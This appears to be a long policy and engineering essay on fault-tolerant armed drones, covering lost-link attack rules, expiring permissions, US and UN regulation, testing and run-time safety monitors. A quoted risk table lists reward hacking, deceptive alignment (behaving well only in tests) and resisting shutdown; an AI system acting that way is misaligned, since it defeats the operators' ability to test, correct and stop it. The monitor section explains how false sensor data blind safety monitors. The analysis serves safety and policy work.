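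A weapon that stays under control should also miss less often. If a motor weakens during the final approach, a fault-tolerant controller can still hit the target vehicle instead of the house beside it. If a child walks into view, a pilot can steer the drone away only if the link works and the drone is still under control. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls human approval of each engagement a natural fail-safe, because the person can stop a malfunctioning weapon before it does more damage. On this view, making armed drones more prone to failure is a poor way to protect civilians.

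The hundred drones can take account of crashes. Let *c* be the share of stopped drones that harm a civilian when they come down. Total harmful events are then

*H* = *N* × [*a* × *e* + (1 − *a*) × *c*].

If *c* is 5 percent, the 80 jammed drones cause 4 harmful crashes, and the 2 wrongful strikes bring the total to 6 harmful events. With resilient control, 70 drones arrive and cause 7 wrongful strikes, while the other 30 cause 1.5 harmful crashes, for a total of 8.5. Harm still rises, but the break-even error rate is now 6.4 percent instead of 2.9 percent.

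Under the formula, if the number of launches and both rates stay the same, each extra arrival replaces a crash, so resilience reduces harm only when *c* is larger than *e*. That could be true for a careful operator whose jammed drones would fall on a city. It is unlikely where jammed drones fall in empty fields, and almost certainly false when the operator is aiming at civilians.

The ability to abort also depends on which kind of resilience the weapon has. A link that survives jamming lets the pilot abort, although the UN monitors' videos show that a pilot may choose not to. If the link is lost and the controller keeps the drone flying, the pilot can no longer abort, and the drone can do so only if its designers gave it a rule for aborting.

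### When navigation outlasts target recognition

So far, every arriving drone in the example has had the same error rate. This understates the resilient weapon's errors, because the extra arrivals are the drones that suffered interference and would previously have been lost.

If the camera degrades on a weapon that has to recognise its own target, an older design might crash and end the mission. A fault-tolerant one can hold its course on motion sensors and a terrain map, much as the PROOF robot kept walking with its camera covered, but it then reaches the target area unable to tell a troop carrier from a bus. Suppose 20 drones would have arrived anyway, with an error rate of 10 percent, and fault tolerance lets 50 more arrive, with an error rate of 30 percent. Together they make 2 + 15 = 17 wrongful strikes, an overall error rate of 24 percent.

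This is less of a concern when a pilot has already marked a vehicle as the target and the software only has to follow it. Even then, nobody is left to notice if the vehicle stops beside a school.

Scharre defines a weapon's *damage potential* as the damage it could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. This depends on how hazardous the task is, the weapon's surroundings and how long correction takes. A failure can also end because the machine stops operating, which fault tolerance delays. A drone that destroys itself in its first attack has little chance to repeat a mistake, but a reusable weapon could continue until it ran out of ammunition. A flaw in shared software could also make many weapons fail in the same way at once.

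Recognition can also degrade when every sensor is working, because the enemy changes its appearance. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives the example of new uniforms. Gravity does not change, so a stabiliser trained at the same time may still work well.

Colijn and Podar list nine technical risks. Most of them concern targeting:

| Risk | What could go wrong | What it concerns |
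|---|---|---|
| Black-box decisions | Operators cannot tell why the system acted as it did | Control and targeting |
| Immeasurability | Tests miss behaviour that nobody thought to measure | Control and targeting |
| Degradation | Accuracy falls as conditions depart from the training data | Mainly targeting |
| No understanding of human values | The weapon attacks a valid target in a crowded market | Targeting |
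| Reward hacking | Told to reduce the sound of gunfire, it attacks anything loud | Targeting |
| Goal misgeneralisation | It tracks aid convoys as enemy movements | Targeting |
| Specification gaming | It attacks bridges and power plants to weaken the enemy | Targeting |
| Deceptive alignment | It identifies targets well in tests but not in use | Targeting |
| Stop button problem | It resists an order to shut down or return | The operator's authority over the weapon |

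Better fault-tolerant control does not fix the targeting risks, and it could help more weapons that have them reach their targets. However, the paper illustrates most of these risks with invented scenarios, and some assume software far more capable than a tracker that follows a marked vehicle. Such a tracker does not plan to deceive its testers or resist shutdown. But a weapon built to keep flying through jamming can still continue after its operators try to recall it, because it never receives the order.

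### Who gains?

Resistance to failure helps states that launch drones in large numbers even if most of the drones still don't arrive, because any increase in the share that get through is useful. Plichta, who studied Ukraine's long-range attacks from June 2022 to January 2025, found that they severely harmed Russia even though air defences could shoot the drones down. Snake Island Institute repeats an estimate that Russia spends about $350,000 on Shahed attack drones for each target hit, if 10 percent get through. Doubling that share would halve the cost per hit.

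Resistance to failure also helps defenders. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* describes attack drones that carry jammers to disrupt the interceptors chasing them. A Ukrainian official played down the change, and early results look mixed. If the jammers start to work, an interceptor that tolerates lost signals would save lives in the cities below. The balance of risks is also better for an interceptor because its intended target has nobody on board. A ban on resilient controllers in all military drones would deny them to these defenders too.

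Non-state groups probably have the most to gain relative to what they have now. A state whose drones are jammed can turn to glide bombs, missiles or artillery, while most armed groups have few alternatives and face opponents with much better electronic warfare. Hezbollah was using fibre-optic drones to overcome jamming about a year and a half after Ukraine fielded its own. But Hezbollah is unusually large and well supplied, and copying a cable is easier than developing a controller, so its experience is weak evidence about what a small terrorist cell could do.

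### The argument about mass attacks

In a July essay, Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety in the United States, argues that building drones capable of mass attacks on civilians requires integrating existing parts more than developing new technology. Jamming has been the most important defence against drones in Ukraine, and autonomy would remove the signals that jamming disrupts. The hardest unsolved part of military autonomy is telling friend from foe among camouflage and decoys, and armies still need people to do it. An attacker who did not care who died would not need that ability. Choussat expects rogue states and terrorists to benefit more than great powers, which already have other means of deterrence.

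The argument exposes a gap in the case for reliability, because fewer misses and the option to abort protect civilians only if the user wants to protect them. The attacker Choussat describes would do more harm with a more reliable weapon.

Choussat's claim that only integration remains is less well supported. Integration has been slow even for Ukraine, which has skilled engineers, state money and daily combat tests. Choussat cites no complete system of the kind he fears, and he leaves the timing open, at 5, 10 or 15 years.

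Work on military drones also gives reasons to doubt that autonomy would defeat defences other than jamming. Justin Bronk's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*, published by RUSI, describes how Russian forces combine nets, added armour, guns and jammers. A drone that resisted jamming would still face the nets, armour and guns. In a passage quoted by UK Defence Journal, Bronk observes that only a small fraction of Ukraine's drones reach their targets, and that fewer still do decisive damage.

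Bronk was writing about armies, though, and a city is much harder to protect. The head of the Kharkiv region's military administration told RBC-Ukraine that covering a city of more than a million people with nets is "simply impossible". Choussat makes the same point about nets and other local defences. Layered defence is therefore a strong objection for a military base, but a much weaker one for the civilian targets that concern Choussat most.

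## What should an armed machine do when it loses its sensors or its operator?

A weapon that can fly through jamming may also be impossible to recall. Its designers therefore have to decide before launch what it will do if a sensor or the radio link fails. The most defensible choice is for the machine to keep control of its flight for as long as possible but lose its permission to attack much sooner.

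### Stopping safely or carrying on

Engineers call a machine *fail-safe* if it stops or enters a harmless state after a fault, and *fail-operational* if it continues its task. A lift with brakes that clamp when the power fails is fail-safe. An airliner must be fail-operational because it has to keep flying after an engine stops.

A drone in the air can't immediately enter a harmless state. The Amazon drones in Oregon switched off their motors, which is safe on the ground, and fell more than 180 feet. A fail-safe design for an aircraft therefore depends on fault-tolerant control, because the aircraft has to fly well enough after a failure to reach a place where it can stop without hurting anyone.

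An armed drone can combine the two approaches, with fail-operational flight control and a fail-safe attack function. If the target or the operator's wishes are in doubt, the drone stops the attack but keeps flying.

US policy leaves more room for attacks than that. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, designers should reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but they need not seek the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, answers that never engaging may be the right outcome if a weapon lacks meaningful human control or targets people.

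### Three drones and three losses

The right response depends partly on what the machine is for. A parcel drone gains little by carrying on, since a late parcel rarely harms anyone. A reconnaissance drone may gain a lot, and the main risk is that it crashes or falls into enemy hands. An armed drone that carries on wrongly can kill people. Applied to one loss at a time, that reasoning gives roughly these rules:

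| What the drone loses | Parcel drone | Reconnaissance drone | Armed drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Navigate by camera and land at the nearest clear site | Continue by camera or terrain matching while the position error stays small | Continue flying in the same way, but attack only if it is certainly inside its permitted area |
| Camera | Return by satellite and land where it needs no view of the ground | Return, unless another sensor can do the job | Break off any attack that relies on recognising the target |
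| Link to the operator | Wait briefly, then land or fly home | Finish the planned route and bring the recordings back | Finish only an attack that a person has already approved, and only for a limited time |

An armed machine often suffers several losses together, because jamming can block satellite signals and the operator's link at once. The machine should then follow the more cautious rule. An armed drone that has lost both its camera and its satellite position can't tell what is below it or exactly where it is, so it has no sound basis for an attack even if its permission is still valid.

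The hardest case is an armed drone that has lost only the link to its operator. It can still fly, navigate and see its target, but it can't check whether anyone still wants the attack.

### What silence on the link means

When a drone stops receiving messages, the enemy may be jamming its link. The operator may still want the attack, or may have tried to cancel it because a bus has pulled up beside the target or a ceasefire has begun. The drone receives nothing in either case. Better signal processing can sometimes detect the jamming, but it can't determine whether the operator still wants the attack.

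The choice can be written as a comparison of costs. Let *M* be the cost of abandoning an attack that the operator still wants, *L* the cost of carrying out one that the operator has cancelled, and *q* the probability of cancellation. Carrying on is better only if

(1 − *q*) × *M* > *q* × *L*, which means *q* < *M*/(*M* + *L*).

If carrying out an attack the operator would have cancelled is nine times as bad as abandoning one the operator still wanted, the drone should stop once *q*, the probability that the operator would have cancelled, reaches 10 percent. This probability rises with time because the situation on the ground keeps changing. If each minute brings a 1 percent chance of something that would make the operator cancel, *q* reaches 10 percent after about ten and a half minutes. If carrying out the unwanted attack is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1 percent and the drone should stop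 after one minute.

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely in a war, but the example shows why neither simple rule works well. If a drone stops the moment its link fails, an enemy can easily stop it by cutting the link. But an operator who loses the link can't stop a drone that carries on indefinitely without it.

Armed forces worry more that an enemy could disable their weapons by blocking communications. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) identifies the ability to operate when communications are degraded or blocked as the expected benefit of autonomous weapons. An article in War on the Rocks argues that these weapons are increasingly critical because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable links. This is a good reason to let a weapon operate without contact for some time, but it doesn't establish how long.

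### Permission that expires

One answer is to give the weapon permission to attack that expires unless the operator renews it. The weapon starts a timer at launch, and each genuine renewal message resets it. If the timer reaches zero, the weapon can no longer attack and follows a planned exit, such as flying home or to an empty area. Train drivers have long used a similar device, a handle that stops the train if they let go.

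This removes the need to determine why contact was lost. The weapon will stop attacking at a known time, whether the enemy has jammed the link or the operator has stopped sending renewals. An operator who wants to cancel can do this by no longer sending them, even if no message can get through.

The drawback is the delay. At 20 metres per second, a drone with a ten-minute permission can travel

20 × 600 = 12,000 metres, or 12 kilometres,

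after its last contact. If it can fly in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 450 square kilometres when the permission expires. Doubling the time doubles the distance but quadruples the area.

| Length of permission | Distance after last contact | Area within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.2 km | 4.5 km² |
| 10 minutes | 12 km | 450 km² |
| 1 hour | 72 km | 16,300 km² |

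A short-lived permission is enough for some military purposes, such as the last seconds of flight past a jammer that protects a single vehicle. But if a weapon is jammed for an hour on a long flight, the permission would have to last so long that it would hardly limit the weapon.

Frequent renewals help because only one has to get through before the permission expires. If the operator's equipment sends one every ten seconds and each has a 95 percent chance of being jammed, a one-minute permission allows six attempts, and all six fail 74 percent of the time. A ten-minute permission allows 60, which all fail only 5 percent of the time. The odds are worse in practice, since a jammer that blocks one message will probably block the next. The messages also need protection against forgery, or an enemy could replay an old renewal and keep the weapon active after its operator had stopped renewing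 its permission.

The 2023 US directive and the UN draft of December 2025 both rely on limits that people set before the attack, and neither requires permission of this kind.

### Limits of time, area and target

A great advantage of limits set before launch is that the weapon can apply them without a link to its operator. Some of these limits are more reliable than others under the faults that a fault-tolerant controller is meant to handle.

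A time limit is the most robust option because the drone can keep time without satellite signals. An ordinary quartz clock on board drifts by only a second or two a day.

An area limit is weaker because it depends on the drone's estimate of its own position. In the earlier example of coasting on motion sensors, a small constant error in measured acceleration put that estimate out by 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes. If the permitted area is a circle with a radius of 5 kilometres, the drone's estimated position must by then be within 3.2 kilometres of the centre to guarantee that the drone is inside. After about 17 minutes the error reaches 5 kilometres, and no estimated position can guarantee this. An enemy could also send false satellite signals that lead the drone across the boundary undetected. A drone should therefore shrink its permitted area as its position becomes less certain, and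 abandon the attack when no area is left.

The third limit is to let the weapon attack only targets that a person has already selected. Many existing weapons work like this, including homing missiles that have no link after launch. The US directive allows an operator to select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. This matters after a lost link because a weapon sent to attack any tank of a given model would have to find its own targets, and no person would have decided on those particular tanks.

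However, target selections go out of date. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres per hour can be more than 8 kilometres away after ten minutes, and the drone may find a similar vehicle in its place. Even with a fixed target such as a bridge, the people on it change. Preselection therefore works best with a short time limit.

When the drone reaches a limit, it still carries an explosive. *Self-destruction* removes the weapon but could injure people underneath. *Self-deactivation* disables the weapon but leaves it in one piece, and residents who find it have no way of knowing it is disabled. A drone that can still fly should reach an empty area before doing either, which is another use for fault-tolerant control.

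### The lost-communications rule in US policy

The 2012 version of the US directive had an explicit rule for a lost link. It applied to *semi-autonomous* weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense required designers of such weapons, when mounted on unmanned platforms, to ensure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" the weapon

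> "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups"

unless an authorised person had selected them beforehand.

Under this rule, a drone whose pilot had marked a tank could finish the attack after the link failed, for example because of jamming. If the tank disappeared into a forest, the drone could not look for another one or choose a new target itself.

The rule did not cover autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets even when the link is working, so it was never a general ban on attacking without a link. The directive relied on senior officials to approve most of those weapons.

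The 2023 version dropped the sentence. Scharre (2023), the official who led the drafting of the old version, doesn't mention this change in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a commentary on the new version that was meant to cover only the most significant changes. Human Rights Watch doesn't mention it either in its detailed comparison of the two versions.

The deletion probably changed less than it seems to. The new text exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone built to start choosing targets when jammed would have such a mode, so it would need the review. Under the 2012 policy, that design would also have gone to senior officials, who could have approved it. The deletion did remove a plain instruction to engineers about what the weapon must not do when communications fail.

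Another rule partly fills the gap. Since 2012 the directive has required weapons to complete their attacks within a time that matches the commander's intentions, and otherwise to end the attack or get further input from the operator. The 2023 version added limits on the area of the attack and other relevant conditions. A weapon that can't stay within these limits and has lost its link can't get further input, so it has to end the attack. Scharre concludes that the department can't field autonomous weapons "that are unbounded in time and geography", and Human Rights Watch, which criticizes much else in the directive, calls the limit on area a positive development.

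This duty to stop is still weaker than permission that expires after contact is lost, because it begins only when the weapon can't stay within its limits. That may be long after the link fails, and the directive sets no maximum for either time or area.

In another respect, the 2023 version made losing the link more serious. The old policy let commanders use certain supervised defensive weapons without special approval, but only to protect places or vehicles with people in them. Scharre points out that those people could have shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The new policy extends this exemption to some weapons with nobody nearby, so their supervisors depend on the communications link to stop them.

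### Two measures in the UN draft

The December 2025 draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), which is only provisionally agreed, suggests two measures for the same problem. States would ensure that people can deactivate an autonomous weapon "in a timely manner" and/or that the weapon has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

Because the draft measure says "and/or", a weapon with either a stop command or an automatic timer would satisfy it. But a stop command sent by radio is useless when the link is down, which is when the operator may need it most. If the draft said "and", the weapon would need both a way for people to stop it and a way to stop without them. The draft also doesn't define "timely", which means seconds for a drone on its final approach but could mean several minutes for one circling over a large area. Testing is needed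 to establish whether a given stop function works.

The other measure bars the weapon from significantly modifying its own "mission parameters" without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would prevent a weapon that loses contact with its operator from extending its own time limit or widening its search. But the draft doesn't define "mission parameters" or "significantly", which creates a problem for fault-tolerant control.

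### Does a controller that retunes itself change the mission?

A fault-tolerant controller may change its own settings in flight without human approval. Zhou and colleagues' quadrotor did so when it lost a rotor. The controllers in DARPA's LINC programme keep updating their model of the vehicle, which could reasonably be called real-time machine learning.

The most natural reading of the draft allows this. Under another of its measures, people should limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks, which are all good candidates for mission parameters. How hard to drive each motor is a control setting, and changing it helps the drone carry out the same mission. The draft mentions machine learning as one way a weapon might alter its mission, and doesn't forbid learning for other purposes.

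| Change after damage | What it alters | Would it breach the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Stops relying on a failed rotor | Control setting | No |
| Flies more slowly and turns less sharply | Control setting | No |
| Gives itself more time because it is now slower | Duration | Yes, if the extension is significant |
| Takes a shorter route outside the permitted area | Geographical scope | Yes |
| Attacks an easier target because it can't reach the first | Target | Yes |

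The last case resembles what Duane Rubertus hoped for in 1982, that the pilot of a damaged aircraft could switch to a less demanding target. If software made that choice instead of a pilot, the weapon would have changed its own mission.

Some descriptions of the idea are broader. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, a British advocacy group's commentary on an earlier version, refers to "preventing changes in systems without meaningful human control". Taken literally, that would cover a controller that compensates for a broken motor. A ban that broad would make weapons more likely to crash and do little for human control over targeting.

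The separation is harder to maintain in a learned controller that turns camera images directly into motor commands. It may have no distinct setting for "target" or "area" that an inspector could compare before and after damage. Designers can avoid the problem by keeping the mission limits in separate software that the controller can't alter and that can block any action outside those limits.

Damage can also make an attack more dangerous without changing its parameters. A drone that has lost a rotor may keep its original target, area and time limit but fly less precisely, which makes it more likely to hit a nearby house. Elsewhere, the draft addresses this by asking states to ensure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects. A controller that repairs itself should therefore estimate its remaining accuracy and break off an attack when that accuracy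 is too low.

### The precedent of self-destructing landmines

Landmines go on working after their users have left, and governments already regulate them. The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II*, adopted in 1996 under the convention that also hosts the talks on autonomous weapons, restricts their use. UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II* notes that a technical annex sets requirements for self-destruction and self-deactivation.

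Unlike the autonomous-weapons draft, the annex contains numbers. For anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance, by aircraft or artillery for example, it sets two limits:

- No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- No more than 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand outside marked and guarded areas. To meet the second limit, each mine needs a backup that deactivates it, for example when a battery runs down. If 10 percent of mines fail to self-destruct, and *d* is the share of those that the backup also fails to disable, then

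0.10 × *d* ≤ 0.001, so *d* ≤ 0.01.

Out of 1,000 mines, up to 100 may be left on the ground after a month, but only one may still work as a mine after four months. The backup therefore has to work in 99 percent of the cases in which self-destruction has failed. To be that reliable, it shouldn't share parts with the self-destruct mechanism, because a hard landing could then break both at once.

The protocol's rules were also difficult to apply to every state and every type of mine. States could postpone compliance for up to nine years for mines they had already produced, and Belarus invoked this clause in 2004, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Later talks on mines other than anti-personnel mines ran into trouble over a similar limit on "active life", meaning how long a mine may remain dangerous, which a 2006 United Nations document lists among the most controversial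 issues.

Self-destructing mines have performed worse in the field than official reliability figures predicted. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the use of roughly 118,000 of these mines by US forces in the 1991 Gulf War. The Defense Department's figure of 99.99 percent reliability implied about 12 duds, but a clearance contractor had reported nearly 2,000 in one of seven sectors in Kuwait.

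Even if the other six sectors had no duds, the failure rate would be about 1.7 percent, more than 150 times the prediction. That rate would still have been well within the 10 percent that the protocol later allowed for self-destruction. The count doesn't show how many duds could still have exploded, so it can't be compared with the limit of 1 in 1,000. Clearance crews had to treat each one as live.

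The numbers don't carry over to drones in flight. A mine stays where it landed, so a delay of 30 days can be tolerable, while a drone can fly 12 kilometres in ten minutes. The more useful parts of the precedent are a numerical failure limit and a backup that works when the main mechanism doesn't. The UN draft on autonomous weapons has neither, so a state could claim to comply even if its self-destruct device failed half the time.

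## How can a failure-tolerant weapon be tested?

A limit on how often a self-destruct device may fail is useful only if someone can measure the failure rate. This is hard for a fault-tolerant weapon, because testers have a huge number of faults to try and an enemy will look for the ones they missed. A sound test programme starts with a list of faults, tries large numbers of them in simulation, and repeats the important ones on real machines. It finishes with live jamming and opponents who try to outwit the weapon. Each stage is more realistic than the one before but costs more, so it allows fewer trials.

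### The fault list

Testers cause faults on purpose to see how a machine responds, which engineers call *fault injection*. For example, Zhou's team hit a propeller with a stick. Testers can also feed the software a false height reading.

Bulusu classifies faults by their origin, where they first appear and their effect. The origin can be an accident, an attack, or a mismatch between the machine and the model in its software. The fault first appears in one of six places, such as the sensors, the controller or the network. Its effect can be wrong values, wrong timing or an outdated model. A team can use the resulting 3 × 6 × 3 = 54 categories as a checklist to see whether it has a test for each one that applies.

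Timing faults are easy to overlook. If a drone flies at 20 metres per second, a position reading that was correct when taken but arrives half a second late is off by 10 metres. Model mismatches are also easy to miss, because nothing has broken. A drone handles differently after it takes on or releases a heavy load, and Bulusu cites crash analyses in which the software kept its old settings and the drone became unstable. Drones with a mismatch can pass laboratory tests and then fail outdoors, when several small deviations coincide. A civilian controller moved to a heavier military drone could easily have this problem.

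### Too many combinations

Suppose a drone has eight sensors, and each can be working, missing, frozen or false. The number of combinations is

4⁸ = 65,536.

Trying each combination of sensor faults in a five-minute flight would take about 228 days of continuous flying. Simulation is much faster. Zhao's team trained its controller on 2,048 simulated drones at once, and 32 batches of that size would cover every combination. But when a fault begins also matters. If each fault can start in any of ten stages of the flight, each sensor has 1 + 3 × 10 = 31 possible histories, and the total is 31⁸, or about 850 billion, which is too many to try even in a simulator.

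A common compromise is *pairwise testing*. Testers choose trials so that every pair of conditions from two different sensors occurs at least once. Each trial covers many pairs, so a few dozen trials are enough.

| What the tests must cover | Number of cases | Cases covered by one trial | Fewest possible trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of conditions | 448 | 28 | 16 |
| Every set of three | 3,584 | 56 | 64 |
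| Every full combination | 65,536 | 1 | 65,536 |

The minimum assumes that no trial repeats a case, which testers usually can't arrange, so real test sets are somewhat larger. Pairwise tests will exercise any failure that needs only two faults, but they are much weaker against failures that need three. Thirty trials can include at most 30 × 56 = 1,680 of the 3,584 sets of three, so they miss more than half.

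Some failures occur only when several faults coincide. Sun and colleagues' quadrotor crashed when it lost a rotor in dim light without satellite positioning, and it would probably have survived any two of these conditions. Testers can reduce the risk by looking more closely at faults that share a cause. Jamming, for instance, often cuts off both the satellite signal and the operator's link, so a test team should test that pair of losses with each other fault on its list.

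### From simulation to damaged hardware

A simulator can reproduce only the effects its designers included. Van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, weakened one rotor of a quadrotor in simulation and in real flights at Delft University of Technology. The simulated drone could still hover with 90 percent of that rotor's thrust gone, but it lost control on every figure-of-eight flight with 80 percent gone. The real drone, with pieces cut from one propeller, could not fly a figure of eight safely after losing only 21.5 percent.

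The real path was smaller and slower than the simulated one, so it should have been easier to fly. The team attributes the drone's lower tolerance for damage in real flight to vibration from the damaged blades, which the simulator left out. A tester who relied on the simulation alone would have greatly overestimated how much damage the drone could take.

As an intermediate step, engineers can connect the real flight computer to simulated sensors, which is called *hardware-in-the-loop* testing. This exposes timing problems and software crashes without risking an aircraft. Flight trials can then concentrate on the cases that looked marginal in simulation. They should also include some that looked safe, to check whether the simulator is reliable.

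### What a clean record proves

Suppose a weapon passes *n* trials without a failure. Its true failure rate *p* may still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. The probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

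This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Zhao and colleagues' drone recovered in all ten of its undisturbed hardware trials, but that result is still consistent with a failure rate of about one in four. Testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the landmine protocol's limit for mines still working after 120 days. If one trial failed, they would need more than 4,700.

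The bound also describes an average over the conditions the testers chose. If they spread 300 trials evenly over 30 combinations of faults, each combination gets ten trials, and the weapon could still fail a quarter of the time under any one combination.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. Trials on the same day against the same jammer are not fully independent. A more serious problem is that an enemy can choose the conditions, so the 3/*n* rule is a poor guide to combat, although it is a reasonable guide to accidents. Suppose exactly one of the 65,536 combinations makes the weapon fail. Testers who try 300 at random have less than a 0.5 percent chance of finding it, and if faults occurred at random, the weapon would almost never fail. But an enemy who discovers the combination can use it every time, against every weapon with the same software.

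### Live jamming and an opponent who learns

Simulated jamming reproduces the interference that designers anticipated. Live jamming adds ground reflections, shielding by the drone's own body, and unexpected behavior from other equipment. It can also disrupt nearby aircraft and phones, so testers need remote ranges and limited hours. Shield AI's reconnaissance drone passed a live jamming test.

In these trials, testers should record both whether the drone passes and how far its estimated position drifts from its true one, because any limit on where it may attack depends on that error.

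In an *operational test*, ordinary military users operate the weapon in conditions close to those of war. The opposing team needs several rounds and permission to study the earlier ones. If a weapon succeeds in 90 percent of attacks in round one, 50 percent in round two and 20 percent in round three, its average is 53 percent, but the last figure better predicts how it will do against an experienced enemy. The success rate of Ukraine's FP-1 drone declined similarly in service. A weapon therefore needs new trials when the enemy changes its methods as well as when engineers change the software.

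The opposing team should try to stop the attack, but it should also try to lure the weapon outside its permitted area, make it strike the wrong object, or keep it attacking after its operator has ordered it to stop.

### Testing the stop function under the same faults

The easiest way to test an abort command is to send it to a healthy weapon over a clear link, and the result can be badly misleading. Suppose the command works 99.9 percent of the time with a clear link and 10 percent of the time under jamming, and that jamming is present on 80 percent of the occasions when an operator wants to abort. The overall success rate is

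0.2 × 99.9% + 0.8 × 10% ≈ 28%.

Fault tolerance makes a weapon harder to test, because each fault it can survive is another condition in which its operator may need to stop it. Testers should therefore repeat every mission test with an abort, an expired timer or a crossed boundary at some point in the flight.

| Fault | Question in the mission test | Question in the stop test |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed link | Can the drone finish an approved attack? | Does its permission to attack expire on time? |
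| False satellite signals | Does it reach the right area? | Does it break off before it leaves the permitted area? |
| Frozen camera image | Does it stay in the air? | Does it abandon an attack that depends on the image? |
| Lost rotor | Can it keep flying? | Can it still reach an empty area? |
| Computer restart | Does it regain control? | Does the timer resume where it stopped? |

The last row shows how a useful recovery feature can defeat a safety feature. If restarting the computer also resets the timer, the weapon gets another period in which it may attack.

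The worst result is a weapon that can still attack but can't be stopped, and a test programme should treat a single case as a failure of the design. Mission results alone would hide such a case, because the same flight would count as a success.

Testing both functions at least doubles the work, but a simple stop function limits the added work. If the stop function is a timer that shares no parts with the main controller, testers can run 3,000 bench trials in a few days, cutting its power, chilling it and feeding it old messages. A stop function inside a large neural network would need far more varied trials, and engineers would have to repeat them after each retraining.

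### Run-time assurance

Because no team can test a complex controller in every situation, some designers put a simpler system in charge of safety. In *run-time assurance*, a monitor watches the main controller and hands control to a trusted backup when a safety limit is in danger. Bulusu lists Simplex, the best-known design of this type, among the standard defences. The monitor repeats the same cycle many times a second:

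1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses the state estimate and a simple model to predict where that command would take the machine.
3. It checks whether the backup could still keep the machine within its limits from there.
4. If so, the command goes to the motors. If not, the backup takes over.
5. The main controller regains control only after the machine has moved well clear of the limit, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

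Take a drone that must stay above a minimum height. Let *m* be its estimated height above that floor, *v* its speed of descent, *t* the delay before the backup responds, *a* the upward acceleration that the backup can produce, and *e* an allowance for error in the estimate. The backup should take over when

*m* ≤ *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*.

A drone descending at 10 metres per second falls 2 metres during a 0.2-second delay, then needs another 10 metres to stop if it decelerates at 5 metres per second squared. With an allowance of 3 metres, the switch to the backup has to happen by 15 metres, however good the backup is.

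This makes testing easier, because the team has to show that the monitor, the switch and the backup work, rather than that a learned controller is safe in every situation. All three can be simple enough to analyse, but they still have to work under the faults on the list. If a damaged rotor halves the available acceleration, the switch has to happen at 2 + 20 + 3 = 25 metres, and a monitor that doesn't account for the damage will switch 10 metres too late.

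False sensor data are a greater danger. If the height reading is 20 metres too high, the monitor will calculate a margin of 15 metres when the drone is already 5 metres below the floor. In the Oregon crashes, a monitor that relied on the same lidar would also have registered the drones as on the ground. The monitor therefore needs at least one source of information that the fault affecting the main controller can't corrupt. It should also widen its margin when its sensor readings conflict, although too wide a margin will keep interrupting healthy flights.

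Run-time assurance works best for limits that engineers can write as inequalities, such as limits on height, speed, time and area. Engineers have no comparable formula for distinguishing a troop carrier from a bus. A monitor can keep an armed drone inside its permitted area but can't guarantee that the drone chooses the right target there.

### Warning from slow recovery

A weapon may pass a test while it is close to losing control, and counting successes won't reveal this. The Delft team looked for a sign of it in the machine's small, routine corrections. As a system approaches instability, it takes longer to recover from a slight push. Climate and ecosystem researchers use this effect, called *critical slowing down*, to look for approaching collapses.

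van Beers and colleagues measured it with the *lag-1 autocorrelation*, which compares each reading with the next after removing slow trends. It usually lies between 0 and 1 here, and a higher value means that disturbances fade more slowly. In the simplest mathematical case, a value of 0.74 means that 22 percent of a push remains five readings later. At 0.83, 39 percent remains.

The method needs no model of the machine. The team first tried it on a simulated cart that balances a pendulum upright, a standard test for controllers. They strengthened the force that tips the pendulum over and ran 100 simulations at each setting:

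| Tipping force | Runs in which the pendulum fell | Median indicator | Average tilt error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of normal | 0% | 0.73 | 0.17° |
| Normal | 0% | 0.74 | 0.14° |
| 2 times normal | 0% | 0.79 | 0.16° |
| 2.5 times normal | 0% | 0.83 | 0.59° |
| 3 times normal | 98% | – | 31° |

The indicator rose before the pendulum began to fall. This is clearest in the row for twice the normal force, where the pendulum was still about as steady as at half force but the indicator had already risen. At 2.5 times the normal force, the tilt error had quadrupled, so an ordinary tilt check would also have given a warning.

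In a second experiment the team made the cart lighter, which made the system react too fast for its controller. At an indicator value of 0.79, falls occurred in 1 percent of these runs but in none of those in the first experiment. A tester would probably have to set the alarm level separately for each type of machine.

The flights with damaged propellers gave a more mixed result. The team flew five hovering flights and five figures of eight at each level of damage. With 21.5 percent of one rotor's thrust missing, the indicator was clearly worse even in a hover, which gave warning of trouble in harder manoeuvres. Three of the five figure-of-eight flights ended in a crash, and in the other two the drone repeatedly climbed out of control. With 14.6 percent missing, the hovering drone looked no different from a healthy one, and the indicator rose only on the figure of eight, which the drone completed.

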